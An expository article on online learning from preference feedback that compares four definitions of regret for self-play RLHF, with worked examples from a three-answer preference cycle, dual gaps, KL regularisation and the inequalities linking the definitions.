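# Online-to-batch conversion and the four definitions of regret in learning from preference feedback

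## What does regret measure when the feedback is a comparison of two answers?

Regret is the standard measure of performance in online learning, where a learner makes a decision in each round and learns from the outcome. It is the difference between the learner's total reward and the total it would have received by following a benchmark, usually the best fixed choice in hindsight. If regret grows more slowly than the number of rounds, the learner's average reward approaches the benchmark's.

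Regret is simple to define when every decision receives a numerical score. Much of the training of language models relies instead on comparisons, in which a person, or another model standing in for one, reads two answers to the same prompt and picks the better one. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is the family of methods that train on such comparisons. In online RLHF, the model keeps collecting new comparisons while it trains, so its regret is meaningful, but there is no single obvious way to define it. *Provably Efficient Regularized Online RLHF with Generalized Bilinear Preferences* (Lee, Hong and colleagues, 2026) gives four definitions. All four are based on a two-player game built from the comparisons, and understanding that game is most of what is needed to understand them.

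### Regret with one choice and a numeric reward

The plainest case is the bandit problem, which takes its name from the slot machine. The learner has a fixed set of options, or "arms". In each round it picks one and receives a random reward whose average depends only on the arm. Write Q* for the average reward of the best arm and X_t for the reward in round t. Regret after T rounds, in the form that *A Framework for Fair Evaluation of Variance-Aware Bandit Algorithms* (2025) gives, is

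R(T) = T·Q* − E[X_1 + … + X_T],

where E denotes the expected value. Suppose the best arm pays 0.7 on average, and the learner spends 100 of its 1,000 rounds on an arm that pays 0.6 and the rest on the best one. Its regret is 100 × 0.1 = 10, or 0.01 per round.

This works because rewards from different rounds add up and because Q* is fixed, so the best arm would have averaged a reward of 0.7 whatever the learner did. Neither condition holds for comparisons. Busa-Fekete, Hüllermeier and El Mesaoudi-Paul (2018), in *Preference-based Online Learning with Dueling Bandits*, survey the older field that replaced the numeric reward with a duel between two arms. They note that regret is harder to define for duels because the learner picks two arms per round and both may be poor, and that it can be unclear which arm is best.

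### The online protocol

A policy, such as a language model, assigns each prompt a probability distribution over answers. The preference function P(y ≻ y' | x) is the probability that answer y beats answer y' for prompt x. *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (Munos, Valko and colleagues, 2023) interprets this as the probability that a randomly chosen human prefers y to y'. The probabilities that y beats y' and that y' beats y sum to 1, so an answer beats itself with probability one half.

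Each round of the protocol that Lee and colleagues study then runs as follows.

1. A prompt arrives at random from a fixed distribution.
2. The learner picks two policies.
3. It samples one answer from each policy.
4. It receives one bit, which records the winning answer. The bit is random: the first answer wins with the probability that P gives it.

The learner controls both policies, so this is a form of self-play. The policy meant for deployment is the max-player, and the other is the min-player. *Online Iterative Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with General Preference Model* (Ye, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) calls them the main agent and the enhancer, because the min-player may serve only to produce informative comparisons.

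Each comparison gives the learner only one bit of information. If y beats y' with probability 0.55, it takes about 400 comparisons of that pair before the edge over a fair coin reaches two standard errors. A more basic problem is that exactly one of the learner's two answers wins each round, however good or bad both are, so a model that produces nonsense on both sides collects as many wins as one that produces excellent answers on both sides. Regret therefore can't be calculated from wins as it can from rewards, and any useful definition has to refer to rivals that the learner may never have played.

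### The preference game

We can include such rivals by extending the preference function from answers to policies. Let J(π, π') be the probability that an answer from π beats an answer from π', averaged over prompts and the two policies' answers. J is then the payoff in a game where one player chooses π and the other chooses π'. Since J(π, π') + J(π', π) = 1, the game is symmetric.

The best response to π is the rival π' that minimizes J(π, π'). A Nash policy is a policy π* with J(π*, π') ≥ 1/2 for every rival π'. *Contextual Dueling Bandits* (Dudík, Hofmann and colleagues, 2015) calls a Nash policy a von Neumann winner, and *A Minimaximalist Approach to Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Swamy, Dann and colleagues, 2024) calls it a minimax winner.

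It isn't obvious that a policy which never falls below one half exists. The argument is short. Let v be the highest payoff that any policy can guarantee against all rivals:

v = max over π of min over π' of J(π, π').

Von Neumann's minimax theorem states that the order of the max and the min makes no difference when players may randomise, so v also equals min over π' of max over π of J(π, π'). Since J(π, π') = 1 − J(π', π), this expression equals 1 minus the highest payoff that the player choosing π' can guarantee. The game is symmetric, so that payoff is also v. Hence v = 1 − v, which gives v = 1/2. A policy that guarantees this payoff is a Nash policy.

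The dual gap of a policy measures its distance from that guarantee:

DGap(π) = 1/2 − min over π' of J(π, π').

The dual gap is never negative, because the rivals include π itself, and π gets exactly one half against itself. The gap is zero exactly when π is a Nash policy. A dual gap of 0.05 means that the worst payoff is 0.45, so the policy wins at least 45% of comparisons against any rival, including one designed with full knowledge of its weaknesses.

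But the 45% is an average over prompts, so a policy that breaks even on nine tenths of prompts and loses every comparison on the remaining tenth also has a dual gap of 0.05. Papers also scale the gap differently. *Efficient Exploration for Iterative Nash Preference Optimization* (Nan, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses a two-sided gap that adds the policy's shortfall in each of the two seats of the game, which by symmetry equals twice the dual gap. Dudík and colleagues score a duel from −1 to 1 rather than 0 to 1, which also doubles the gap. In both cases, a gap of 0.1 corresponds to the 45% guarantee.

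### Scores, and a cycle that no score fits

Most RLHF in practice avoids the game by assuming that answers have scores. The Bradley-Terry model gives each answer y to a prompt x a number r(x, y) and sets

P(y ≻ y' | x) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(x, y) − r(x, y')))).

The probability that one answer is preferred to another depends only on the difference in their scores. Equal scores give a probability of 0.5, and a difference of ln 4 ≈ 1.39 gives 0.8. Standard RLHF fits the scores to a set of comparisons and then trains the language model to produce answers that score well. If this model of preferences holds, some answer to each prompt has the highest score, so we can again define something close to ordinary regret.

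Take one prompt with three possible answers, A, B and C, where A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each with probability 0.8. The table gives the probability that the row's answer beats the column's.

| | against A | against B | against C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| B | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| C | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.5 |

Suppose A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each 80% of the time. Bradley-Terry would need r(A) − r(B), r(B) − r(C) and r(C) − r(A) all to equal ln 4, but these differences sum to zero, while 3 ln 4 is about 4.16. Changing the formula doesn't help, because any score that puts the winner of each pair higher would need r(A) > r(B) > r(C) > r(A). *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (Liu, Long and colleagues, 2025) proves that if no pair is tied, a score that ranks every pair correctly exists exactly when there is no cycle.

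One can still fit a Bradley-Terry model to data from the cycle. Munos and colleagues show that the best fit reproduces each answer's average win rate against the policy that supplied the data. If that policy gives the three answers equally often, each has an average win rate of one half, so the fit assigns them equal scores and predicts 0.5 for every pair. The fit is therefore the same for raters with strong cyclic preferences as for raters with no preference. A small imbalance in the data will push one score slightly above the others, and a policy that maximises the score will give that answer every time. If that answer is A, a policy that always answers C beats it in 80% of comparisons.

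The cycle also lacks a Condorcet winner, a single answer that beats every other answer more than half the time, because A loses to C, B to A, and C to B. Most early work on dueling bandits assumed that a Condorcet winner exists, as Dudík and colleagues point out. It is a weaker assumption than Bradley-Terry. Liu and colleagues give an example with four answers, where three form a cycle and the fourth beats them with probabilities 0.53, 0.52 and 0.51. No set of scores ranks every pair correctly, yet the fourth answer is a Condorcet winner, and the Nash policy always gives it. Liu and colleagues also prove that, without ties, a Nash policy that always gives the same answer exists only if there is a Condorcet winner.

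So in the three-answer cycle the Nash policy has to randomise. Let a, b and c be the probabilities with which a policy answers A, B and C. From the table, its payoffs are

- against A: 0.5 + 0.3(c − b)
- against B: 0.5 + 0.3(a − c)
- against C: 0.5 + 0.3(b − a)

All three reach 0.5 only if c is at least b, a is at least c, and b is at least a, so a = b = c. The uniform policy is therefore the only Nash policy, and it gets exactly 0.5 against every rival. "Always A" has a dual gap of 0.3. A policy that answers A, B and C with probabilities 5/12, 3/12 and 4/12 has a dual gap of 0.05, because the best response to it, "always C", beats it 55% of the time.

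Groups of perfectly consistent people can produce cycles, a result known as Condorcet's paradox. If a third of raters rank three answers A, B, C, a third rank them B, C, A and a third rank them C, A, B, then A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each with a two-thirds majority. Any one ranking agrees with at most two of the three preferences in the cycle, so the three majorities sum to at most 2, and equal majorities can't exceed two thirds. The majorities in the table are 0.8 each and sum to 2.4, so that cycle needs some raters who are inconsistent themselves. The table uses 0.8 to keep the arithmetic simple, and any probability above one half would lead to the same Nash policy.

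Liu and colleagues also prove that, with at least three raters who draw their rankings independently from a standard random model, the probability of a cycle among the answers approaches 1 exponentially fast as the number of answers grows. Under the same model, the probability of a Condorcet winner goes to zero. This second result matters more here, because a cycle among three bad answers would leave the Nash policy unchanged. Both results assume that no answer's popularity weight exceeds another's by more than a fixed factor, which is plausible when the prompt asks for a poem but implausible when it is an arithmetic problem with one right answer.

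The empirical evidence for cyclic preferences is suggestive but harder to interpret. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) describes cycles in the repeated pairwise choices of language models and traces them to a mixture of several consistent orderings. These cycles matter wherever a model is the judge. Ye and colleagues trained two judges from the same 8-billion-parameter model on the same data: a Bradley-Terry scorer and a pairwise judge that reads both answers together. On reasoning questions, the pairwise judge was right 94.8% of the time, compared with 87.8% for the Bradley-Terry scorer, while the two were about equal on chat. This is a reason to model pairs directly, but it doesn't prove that preferences are cyclic, because errors may be easier to spot when a judge sees both answers.

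### The penalty for leaving a reference model

In practice the training objective has another term. Developers start from a reference model, π_ref, and penalise the new policy for moving away from it. The usual penalty is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence,

KL(π, π_ref) = the average of ln(π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)) over prompts x and answers y from π.

The penalty is zero when π matches the reference model and grows as π puts weight on answers that the reference model rarely gives. Ye and colleagues include it because a learned preference model tends to be accurate only near its training data, human raters make mistakes, and the penalty keeps the final policy random instead of letting it settle on one answer per prompt.

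The regularised game charges both players:

J_λ(π, π') = J(π, π') − λ·KL(π, π_ref) + λ·KL(π', π_ref).

The regularisation weight λ sets how strongly a policy is penalised for departing from the reference model. Lee and colleagues write it as 1/η, and Nan and colleagues as β. Lee and colleagues also allow penalties other than KL, as long as they are strongly convex, which roughly means that they curve upwards everywhere by at least a fixed amount. The penalties cancel in the sum of J_λ(π, π') and J_λ(π', π), so the sum is still 1. The game therefore remains symmetric, and its value is still one half by a version of the minimax theorem that covers curved payoffs. Best response, Nash policy and dual gap keep their definitions, with J_λ in place of J. Munos and colleagues prove that the game with the KL penalty has exactly one Nash policy.

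What changes is the meaning of the numbers. Suppose the reference model in the three-answer example answers A 60% of the time and B and C 20% each. With λ = 1 the Nash policy of the regularised game stays close to it, at about 59% A, 18% B and 23% C. With λ = 0.1 it moves to about 40% A, 21% B and 39% C, still some way from uniform. That second policy has a regularised dual gap of zero, and yet "always C" beats it in about 55.5% of plain comparisons. The rival gains 0.055 in win rate over an even split but pays a penalty of 0.1 × ln 5 ≈ 0.16 for straying so far from the reference model. In general, a regularised dual gap of 0.05 guarantees only that

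J(π, π') ≥ 0.45 + λ·KL(π, π_ref) − λ·KL(π', π_ref),

and the guarantee weakens as the rival moves away from the reference model. The plain reading, "wins at least 45% against anyone", belongs to the unregularised game.

### Why the definition of regret stays open

In this setting, the Nash policy cannot replace the best arm as the benchmark for regret. In the three-answer cycle, the Nash policy is uniform and scores exactly 0.5 against everything, so a learner that always answers A would have zero regret, even though "always C" beats that learner four times in five. The benchmark has to be a rival that exploits the learner's weaknesses, and there is more than one reasonable way to choose it.

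Choosing a definition of regret partly means choosing which policies' losses to count. Suppose that in every round the max-player plays the uniform policy and the min-player plays "always A" to gather comparisons. The max-player's dual gap is zero and the min-player's is 0.3. If regret counts only the policy meant for deployment, which is the max-player's, it is zero. If it counts both policies, it grows every round. Older regret measures for dueling bandits usually counted both arms and compared them with a Condorcet winner, which the cycle doesn't have.

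The definition of regret also depends on whether the rival may change from round to round. In a bandit problem this makes no difference, because the same arm has the highest average reward in every round. In a preference game, the strongest rival depends on what the learner plays. Suppose the learner's max-player answers A in one round and B in the next. The best response is C in the first round and A in the second, and each wins with probability 0.8, which is 0.3 above an even split. If the rival may change, the learner's total shortfall is 0.6. If the rival must stay the same, the strongest is A, which ties with the learner in the first round and beats it in the second, so the shortfall is 0.3.

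## What are the four definitions of regret?

The two open choices, whose losses to count and whether the rival may change between rounds, combine in four ways, and Lee and colleagues define one regret for each combination. Let π_t be the max-player's policy in round t and μ_t the min-player's. Each definition tests these policies against rival policies, called comparators. The comparator σ faces the max-player and the comparator ρ faces the min-player. With every sum Σ running over the rounds t = 1, …, T, the definitions are:

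- Average-Nash regret = max over ρ and σ of Σ [J_λ(ρ, μ_t) − J_λ(π_t, σ)]
- Average-Best-Response regret = Σ max over ρ and σ of [J_λ(ρ, μ_t) − J_λ(π_t, σ)]
- Max-Nash regret = max over σ of Σ [1/2 − J_λ(π_t, σ)]
- Max-Best-Response regret = Σ max over σ of [1/2 − J_λ(π_t, σ)]

| | One comparator for all rounds | A new comparator in each round |
|---|---|---|
| Both players count | Average-Nash | Average-Best-Response |
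| Only the max-player counts | Max-Nash | Max-Best-Response |

The table's row determines whether the min-player's policy μ_t appears in the formula, and its column determines whether the maximum is outside or inside the sum.

### The formulas in words

Max-Best-Response regret is the easiest of the four to interpret. It adds up the max-player's dual gaps. The dual gap in a round is how far the max-player's win probability falls below one half against that round's best response. A max-player with a dual gap of 0.05 in each of 1,000 rounds has a regret of 50.

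Max-Nash regret is the max-player's total shortfall over T rounds against a single rival policy. The rival is chosen in hindsight, with all T of the max-player's policies known, to make this total as large as possible. It stays the same across rounds but, like any policy, can respond differently to different prompts.

Symmetry simplifies the Average definitions. The best ρ against the min-player gets one half plus the min-player's dual gap, and the best σ holds the max-player to one half minus the max-player's dual gap. Subtracting cancels the halves, so Average-Best-Response regret is the sum over rounds of both players' dual gaps. Likewise, Average-Nash regret is the sum of the Max-Nash regrets of the two players' sequences. In Average-Nash regret, each player has its own fixed rival, and the two rivals can be different policies.

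The terms "Average" and "Nash" are misleading. Average-Nash regret is not divided by two, so a learner that uses the same policy for both players has an Average-Nash regret twice its Max-Nash regret. The comparator in the Nash-type definitions is whichever fixed policy exploits the learner most, which is generally not a Nash policy.

Elsewhere in game theory, "Nash" in the name of a regret does refer to the equilibrium. Vyas and Bullins (2026), in *Online Min-Max Optimization*, discuss a "dynamic Nash equilibrium regret", the absolute difference between the payoff the two players produced and the value of the game. In the preference game this would be |Σ J(π_t, μ_t) − T/2|. It is zero whenever the two players use the same policy, however bad, so it would be useless for self-play. Vyas and Bullins also construct a sequence of games where this regret stays bounded even though the players' average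 strategies never approach the equilibrium of the summed game.

### Where the maximum stands

The earlier example, in which a max-player answers A and then B in the three-answer cycle, shows the effect of moving the maximum. The table gives the max-player's shortfall, 1/2 − J, against each rival in the plain game (λ = 0).

| Rival | Round 1 (max-player answers A) | Round 2 (max-player answers B) | Total |
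|---|---|---|---|
| Always A | 0 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Always B | −0.3 | 0 | −0.3 |
| Always C | 0.3 | −0.3 | 0 |

Max-Nash regret has the maximum outside the sum, so we add along each row and take the largest total, which is the fixed rival's 0.3. For Max-Best-Response regret, the maximum is inside the sum, and adding the largest entry in each column gives the changing rival's 0.6. "Always C" is the strongest rival in round 1 but loses its whole gain in round 2, so only a rival that can change between rounds keeps that gain. Allowing rivals to randomise doesn't change either number, because their totals are weighted averages of the three rows.

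Suppose the min-player answers C in both rounds. B beats C with probability 0.8, so the min-player has a shortfall of 0.3 per round against "always B". The same rival is best in both rounds, so the position of the maximum makes no difference here, and the min-player contributes 0.6 either way. The four definitions therefore give four different numbers for the same two rounds:

| | One comparator for all rounds | A new comparator in each round |
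|---|---|---|
| Both players count | 0.9 | 1.2 |
| Only the max-player counts | 0.3 | 0.6 |

A comparator that is allowed to change can also stay fixed, so the regret in the right-hand column is never smaller than the regret in the left. *No-Regret Learning in Time-Varying Zero-Sum Games* (2022) uses the same step, moving a maximum inside a sum, to bound each player's regret by the two players' cumulative duality gap.

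When λ is above zero, comparators pay the penalty too, which usually makes the strongest comparator a random policy.

### Average-Nash regret and learning in games

Lee and colleagues trace Average-Nash regret to work by Yoav Freund and Robert Schapire in 1999 on no-regret learning in games. That field studies what happens when each player of a repeated game runs an algorithm that keeps its own regret small. From this angle it may seem strange that the payoff the players actually produced, J(π_t, μ_t), is missing from the formula. It's missing because it cancels. Measured in the usual way, against what the opponent really did, the two players' individual regrets are

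- for the max-player: max over ρ of Σ J(ρ, μ_t) − Σ J(π_t, μ_t)
- for the min-player: Σ J(π_t, μ_t) − min over σ of Σ J(π_t, σ)

and their sum is exactly Average-Nash regret.

There are two ways to divide the same total between the players, and they can give different results. In the two-round example, the max-player's payoffs against "always C" are 0.2 and 0.8, which sum to 1. Always answering B would have earned 1.6, so the max-player's individual regret is 0.6. The min-player held the max-player to 1, and "always A" would have held it to 0.7, so the min-player's individual regret is 0.3. But the max-player's Max-Nash regret was 0.3, and the min-player contributed 0.6. The splits differ because individual regret counts the success of "always B" as an opportunity that the max-player missed, while Lee and colleagues' definitions count it as a weakness of the min-player.

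Someone choosing a policy to deploy benefits more from knowing its weaknesses than from knowing about missed chances against the min-player, because the learner made up that opponent.

### The max-player's regret and self-play

The other definitions come from research on self-play in Markov games, which are multi-step games where the players' moves also influence what situation comes next. Lee and colleagues credit this line of work, starting with Bai and Jin in 2020, with the idea of counting only the max-player. However, Bai and Jin's paper, *Provable Self-Play Algorithms for Competitive Reinforcement Learning*, counts both players. It uses the Average-Best-Response form, which adds up, over all episodes, how much a best response could gain against the current min-player and how much a best response could take from the current max-player. Bai and Jin call this a strong notion of regret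 because the best response can differ from one episode to the next.

*The Power of Exploiter* (2021) defines regret for the max-player alone, as the sum over episodes of the game's value minus the max-player's payoff against a best response. The preference game has value one half, so the definition becomes Max-Best-Response regret. This narrower definition suits the paper's algorithm. The main player follows an equilibrium policy computed from optimistic estimates of the game, while the exploiter attacks the main player's weaknesses so that the data expose them. An exploiter can do this well and still be very easy to beat, so there is little reason to count its losses.

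Later papers kept this arrangement but changed the second player's name. *A Self-Play Posterior Sampling Algorithm for Zero-Sum Markov Games* (Xiong, Zhong and colleagues, 2022) uses the same regret and calls the second player a "booster". In *Maximize to Explore* (2023), the min-player approximates the best response to the max-player, again to help the max-player learn.

Ye and colleagues applied the max-player's gap to language models. Their min-player, the enhancer, plays the policy whose comparisons with the main agent are the most uncertain given the data so far. Their online guarantee is that, with enough rounds and enough comparisons per round, at least one of the main agent's iterates has a small regularised dual gap. They don't define a cumulative regret, but *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) sums the same gap over rounds, which gives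 Max-Best-Response regret with a KL penalty.

Their algorithm shows how much leaving out the min-player can change the regret. In each round it draws one answer from the max-player and the other from the reference model. The reference model never improves, so unless it is already the Nash policy, both Average regrets grow in proportion to T. The reference model from the earlier example, which answers A 60% of the time and B and C 20% each, has a regularised dual gap of about 0.028 when λ = 0.1. Over 1,000 rounds it would add about 28 to either Average regret, even if the max-player were perfect from the start. Wu and colleagues prove that the max-player's regret, however, grows only logarithmically with T. Of these regrets, only the max-player's concerns the policy that users would deploy.

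### External, dynamic and swap regret

Lee and colleagues add that the Nash type is known in the classical literature as external regret, which is correct. The best-response type is known in online learning as dynamic regret, although they equate it with internal (swap) regret, which is a different quantity.

External regret, which Vyas and Bullins call static regret, is the standard kind and is measured against the best fixed choice. Average-Nash regret is the sum of the two players' external regrets, by the cancellation above. Max-Nash regret is the external regret of a player whose opponent always uses an identical copy of its policy. That player gets exactly one half in every round, which explains the 1/2 in the formula.

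*On the Convergence of No-Regret Learning Dynamics in Time-Varying Games* (2023) defines dynamic regret by comparing the learner with a sequence of comparators, one for each round. The most demanding version uses the best response in every round. With that version, Average-Best-Response regret is the sum of the two players' dynamic regrets, since the actual payoffs cancel again. Max-Best-Response regret is the dynamic regret of a player facing a copy of itself.

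Swap regret compares the learner's play with a version edited by a fixed rule. The rule replaces each action with another, such as "wherever you answered A, answer C instead, and wherever you answered B, answer A". It may depend on the learner's action but not on the round number or what the rival did. Internal regret is similar but allows only one such replacement.

All three differ on the cycle. Suppose the rival answers A, B and C in turn. Every fixed answer ties once, wins with probability 0.8 once and wins with probability 0.2 once, for a total of 1.5 expected wins, counting a tie as half a win. The best response to each answer wins with probability 0.8, for a total of 2.4.

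| Learner's answers | Total payoff | External regret | Swap regret | Dynamic regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, A, A | 1.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.9 |
| A, B, C | 1.5 | 0 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| C, A, B | 2.4 | −0.9 | 0 | 0 |

The learner that always answers A does as well as any fixed answer, so it has no external regret. It has no swap regret either, because a swap rule can only turn one repeated answer into another. Playing the best response each round would have earned 0.3 more per round on average, so its dynamic regret is 0.9. The learner that copies the rival also earns 1.5, but it has swap regret, because replacing A with C, B with A and C with B would turn every tie into a likely win.

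The last learner plays the best response each time and beats every fixed answer, which makes its external regret negative. Swap regret can't be negative, as *Uncoupled Learning Dynamics with O(log T) Swap Regret in Multiplayer Games* (2022) points out, because one of the permitted rules is to change nothing.

The name matters because a bound on swap regret doesn't carry over to the best-response type, even when it holds for both players. Suppose the max-player answers A for three rounds, then B for three, then C for three, while the min-player cycles through A, B and C. Every pair of answers occurs exactly once in the nine rounds. In the three rounds where a player gives a particular answer, the other player gives A, B and C once each, so no replacement rule helps, and both players have zero swap regret. But both players' answers are predictable in every round, with a dual gap of 0.3. The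 Max-Best-Response regret is 9 × 0.3 = 2.7 and the Average-Best-Response regret is 5.4, the highest that any two policies could reach in this game.

Low dynamic regret is hard to achieve in most online learning because the learner would have to anticipate an environment it doesn't control. The bounds of Vyas and Bullins reflect this. For strongly curved payoffs, their static measure grows at most like log T, while their bound for a dynamic measure also has a term of order √(T·V_T·log T), where V_T measures the uncertainty in the sequence of games. Low dynamic regret is more realistic in self-play, where the preference game stays the same and the learner chooses both players' policies. The learner can keep its Max-Best-Response regret low without predicting a rival's next move if the max-player's policies are close to a Nash policy in nearly all rounds.

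## How large can one regret be when another is small?

A guarantee for one kind of regret is more useful if it also bounds the others. Some bounds hold in every game and follow from the definitions in a few lines. Any further bounds depend on the game, because the same play can have zero regret under one definition and the largest possible regret under another.

### Splitting the Average regrets in two

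In every round, both Average definitions use the expression J_λ(ρ, μ_t) − J_λ(π_t, σ). The payoffs of the two seats sum to 1, so J_λ(ρ, μ_t) = 1 − J_λ(μ_t, ρ). Substituting this gives

J_λ(ρ, μ_t) − J_λ(π_t, σ)
= 1 − J_λ(μ_t, ρ) − J_λ(π_t, σ)
= [1/2 − J_λ(μ_t, ρ)] + [1/2 − J_λ(π_t, σ)].

The first bracket is the min-player's shortfall against ρ, and the second is the max-player's shortfall against σ. Neither bracket contains both rivals, so we can choose the worst ρ and the worst σ separately. This works whether we take the maximum after adding up the rounds or inside each round. Hence

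- Average-Nash regret = the max-player's Max-Nash regret + the min-player's Max-Nash regret
- Average-Best-Response regret = the max-player's Max-Best-Response regret + the min-player's Max-Best-Response regret

The min-player's regrets here use the same formulas as the max-player's, with μ_t in place of π_t.

If both players use the same policy in every round, the two parts are equal and each Average regret is exactly twice the matching Max regret. This is true of Explore-Then-Commit, one of the two algorithms that Lee and colleagues analyse. Both players follow one exploration policy for a set number of rounds, then play the Nash policy of the estimated game for the remaining rounds. Doubling any bound on the algorithm's Max-Best-Response regret therefore gives a bound on the Average version. In their other algorithm, Greedy Sampling, the min-player explores in every round, so the Average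 regrets usually grow in proportion to T, as they do for Wu and colleagues' algorithm.

### Why neither part can be negative

The best-response type adds up dual gaps, which are never negative because a rival can copy the player's policy.

A fixed comparator can be the Nash policy, even though it can't copy a policy that keeps changing. No policy has a win rate above one half against the Nash policy, so the player's shortfall is nonnegative in every round and in total. *On the Convergence of No-Regret Learning Dynamics in Time-Varying Games* uses the same comparator to show that dynamic regret is nonnegative when the game itself changes.

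The Nash policy usually randomises, so this argument assumes that rivals may mix their answers. A second argument doesn't need that assumption. If each of the max-player's T policies is matched against all T of them, the T² shortfalls sum to zero, because the shortfall of π_s against π_t is minus the shortfall of π_t against π_s. So at least one of the T policies can serve as a fixed rival against which the T policies' shortfalls total zero or more. This covers the setting of Nan and colleagues, where learner and rivals choose from a finite list of policies.

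Ordinary external regret can be negative. The learner that answered C, A, B against a rival's A, B, C had a regret of −0.9. The rival's external regret is +0.9, because it earned 0.6 and any fixed answer would have earned 1.5. The two regrets cancel, so the pair's Average-Nash regret is zero.

### The order of the four

A rival that may change can always choose to stay the same, so each Nash-type regret is at most the matching best-response type. Lee and colleagues use both of these inequalities in their appendix, and Nan and colleagues prove the one for the max-player. The comparison between Max and Average isn't in Lee and colleagues' appendix, but it follows from the split above: an Average regret is a Max regret plus something that is never negative. Together these give two chains:

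- Max-Nash ≤ Average-Nash ≤ Average-Best-Response
- Max-Nash ≤ Max-Best-Response ≤ Average-Best-Response

So Max-Nash regret is always the smallest and Average-Best-Response regret always the largest. A bound on the largest limits all four.

Older work contains similar orderings. In *Efficient and Optimal Algorithms for Contextual Dueling Bandits under Realizability*, Saha and Krishnamurthy (2021) prove that their best-response regret is at least the regret against any fixed distribution over arms. When they compare it with the policy regret of Dudík and colleagues, they need an extra term of √(T·log(|Π|/δ)), where |Π| is the number of policies and δ is the probability that the bound fails. They need this term because the policy regret is computed from the arms the learner actually drew, while the best-response regret averages over the learner's random choices. The chains above don't need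 it because they compare averages with averages.

### Two regrets that cannot be ranked

Average-Nash and Max-Best-Response are each in the middle of one chain, and neither bounds the other. The three-answer cycle shows this in the plain game (λ = 0) over T = 900 rounds. A rival that knows which answer a player will give next can gain 0.3 in that round.

| How the players behave | Max-Nash | Average-Nash | Max-Best-Response | Average-Best-Response |
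|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both cycle through A, B, C | 0 | 0 | 270 | 540 |
| Max-player uniform, min-player always A | 0 | 270 | 0 | 270 |
| Max-player cycles, min-player always A | 0 | 270 | 270 | 540 |

In the first row, each player gives each answer 300 times. Any fixed answer ties in 300 rounds, gains 0.3 in another 300 and loses 0.3 in the other 300, for a total of zero. Mixing the answers doesn't help a fixed rival, so both Nash-type regrets are zero. A changing rival plays C against A, A against B and B against C. It gains 0.3 in each of the 900 rounds, or 270 in total against each player.

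In the second row, the max-player plays the Nash policy and has no regret of either type. The min-player never changes, so "always C" is the best response in every round and gains 270 whether or not the rival is allowed to change.

Average-Nash regret is therefore 0 in the first row and 270 in the second, while Max-Best-Response regret is 270 in the first and 0 in the second. Neither regret can be bounded by a constant multiple of the other, because each is zero in a row where the other is 270. The table also shows that a bound on Max-Nash regret alone can guarantee little. Max-Nash regret is zero in every row, while Average-Best-Response regret reaches 540, the maximum possible in this game over 900 rounds.

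*No-Regret Learning in Time-Varying Zero-Sum Games* finds a similar pattern among three measures for games in general. The cumulative duality gap bounds both each player's individual regret and the dynamic Nash equilibrium regret, and it can be much larger than either. Those two are incomparable with each other. In the preference game, the two individual regrets sum to Average-Nash regret, and the cumulative duality gap is Average-Best-Response regret. For a game that doesn't change, the best known bounds the paper lists are constant in T for individual regret and of order √T for the cumulative duality gap. These bounds assume that players learn the expected payoff of every option after each round. They are upper bounds, so they don't prove that the duality gap has to be harder to control.

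There is firmer evidence that best-response regret can be harder to keep low than regret against a fixed policy. Saha and Krishnamurthy assume realizability, meaning that the true preference function is in the class the learner searches. They note that without this assumption no learner can guarantee best-response regret that grows more slowly than T, whereas regret against a fixed policy can still be kept low.

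### The difference comes from movement

Learning algorithms can behave much like a player that cycles through three fixed answers. In *Cycles in adversarial regularized learning*, Mertikopoulos, Papadimitriou and Piliouras (2017) study regularised learning algorithms that play each other in a zero-sum game. They prove that almost every trajectory returns arbitrarily close to its starting point infinitely often, whichever regulariser each player uses. The regulariser smooths the players' updates without changing the payoffs, so these results apply to the unregularised game. A learner that keeps returning to an exploitable policy keeps adding to its best-response regret. But if its policies average out to something near the Nash policy, no fixed rival gains much from the cycling.

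In the plain game, the distance that the policies travel also limits how far the two types can be apart. Let π̄ be the mixture policy, which picks one of the T iterates at random for each prompt and answers with it. A fixed rival's average gain over the rounds is its gain against π̄, so the best possible gain against π̄ is Max-Nash regret divided by T. In a particular round, a rival can gain more than this only because π_t differs from π̄. If payoffs for individual answers lie in a range of width r, the extra gain is at most r times the total variation distance between the two policies, which is half the sum of the absolute differences in their probabilities. Adding up the rounds gives

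Max-Best-Response ≤ Max-Nash + r × (the sum over rounds of the distance between π_t and π̄).

In the cycle, r = 0.6 and "always A" is 2/3 away from uniform, so the bound is 0 + 900 × 0.4 = 360, while the true value is 270. For a learner whose policies settle early, the last term stays small and the two types of regret are nearly equal.

### When a changing rival has no advantage

The two types of regret are equal if one rival is the best response to every policy. In the plain game, this happens under Bradley-Terry. The probability that y beats y' rises with the score of y, whatever y' is, so the highest-scored answer does better than any other answer against every opponent, and therefore against every policy. A rival that gives the highest-scored answer to each prompt is the best response in all T rounds and gains nothing from changing between rounds. Max-Nash then equals Max-Best-Response,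 and Average-Nash equals Average-Best-Response.

The argument also holds under strong stochastic transitivity, a weaker assumption that includes Bradley-Terry as a special case. Busa-Fekete and colleagues list it among the standard assumptions for dueling bandits. If x beats y, x's edge over y is the amount by which its winning probability exceeds one half. Strong stochastic transitivity requires that if x beats y and y beats z, then x's edge over z is at least as large as both x's edge over y and y's edge over z. *The Sampling Complexity of Condorcet Winner Identification in Dueling Bandits* (2026) points out that this implies the only two facts the argument needs, which are that a Condorcet winner exists and that every other answer suffers its largest loss against that winner.

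A Condorcet winner alone is not enough, even without cycles. Suppose W beats A and B with probability 0.6 each, and A beats B with probability 0.9. The ranking is W, A, B, but B loses more heavily to A than to W. Let the max-player answer A in 600 rounds and B in 300.

- "Always W" gains 0.1 in every round, for a total of 90.
- "Always A" gains nothing in the first 600 rounds and 0.4 in each of the other 300, for a total of 120.
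- A changing rival plays W against A and A against B, for a total of 60 + 120 = 180.

Max-Nash regret is 120 and Max-Best-Response regret is 180.

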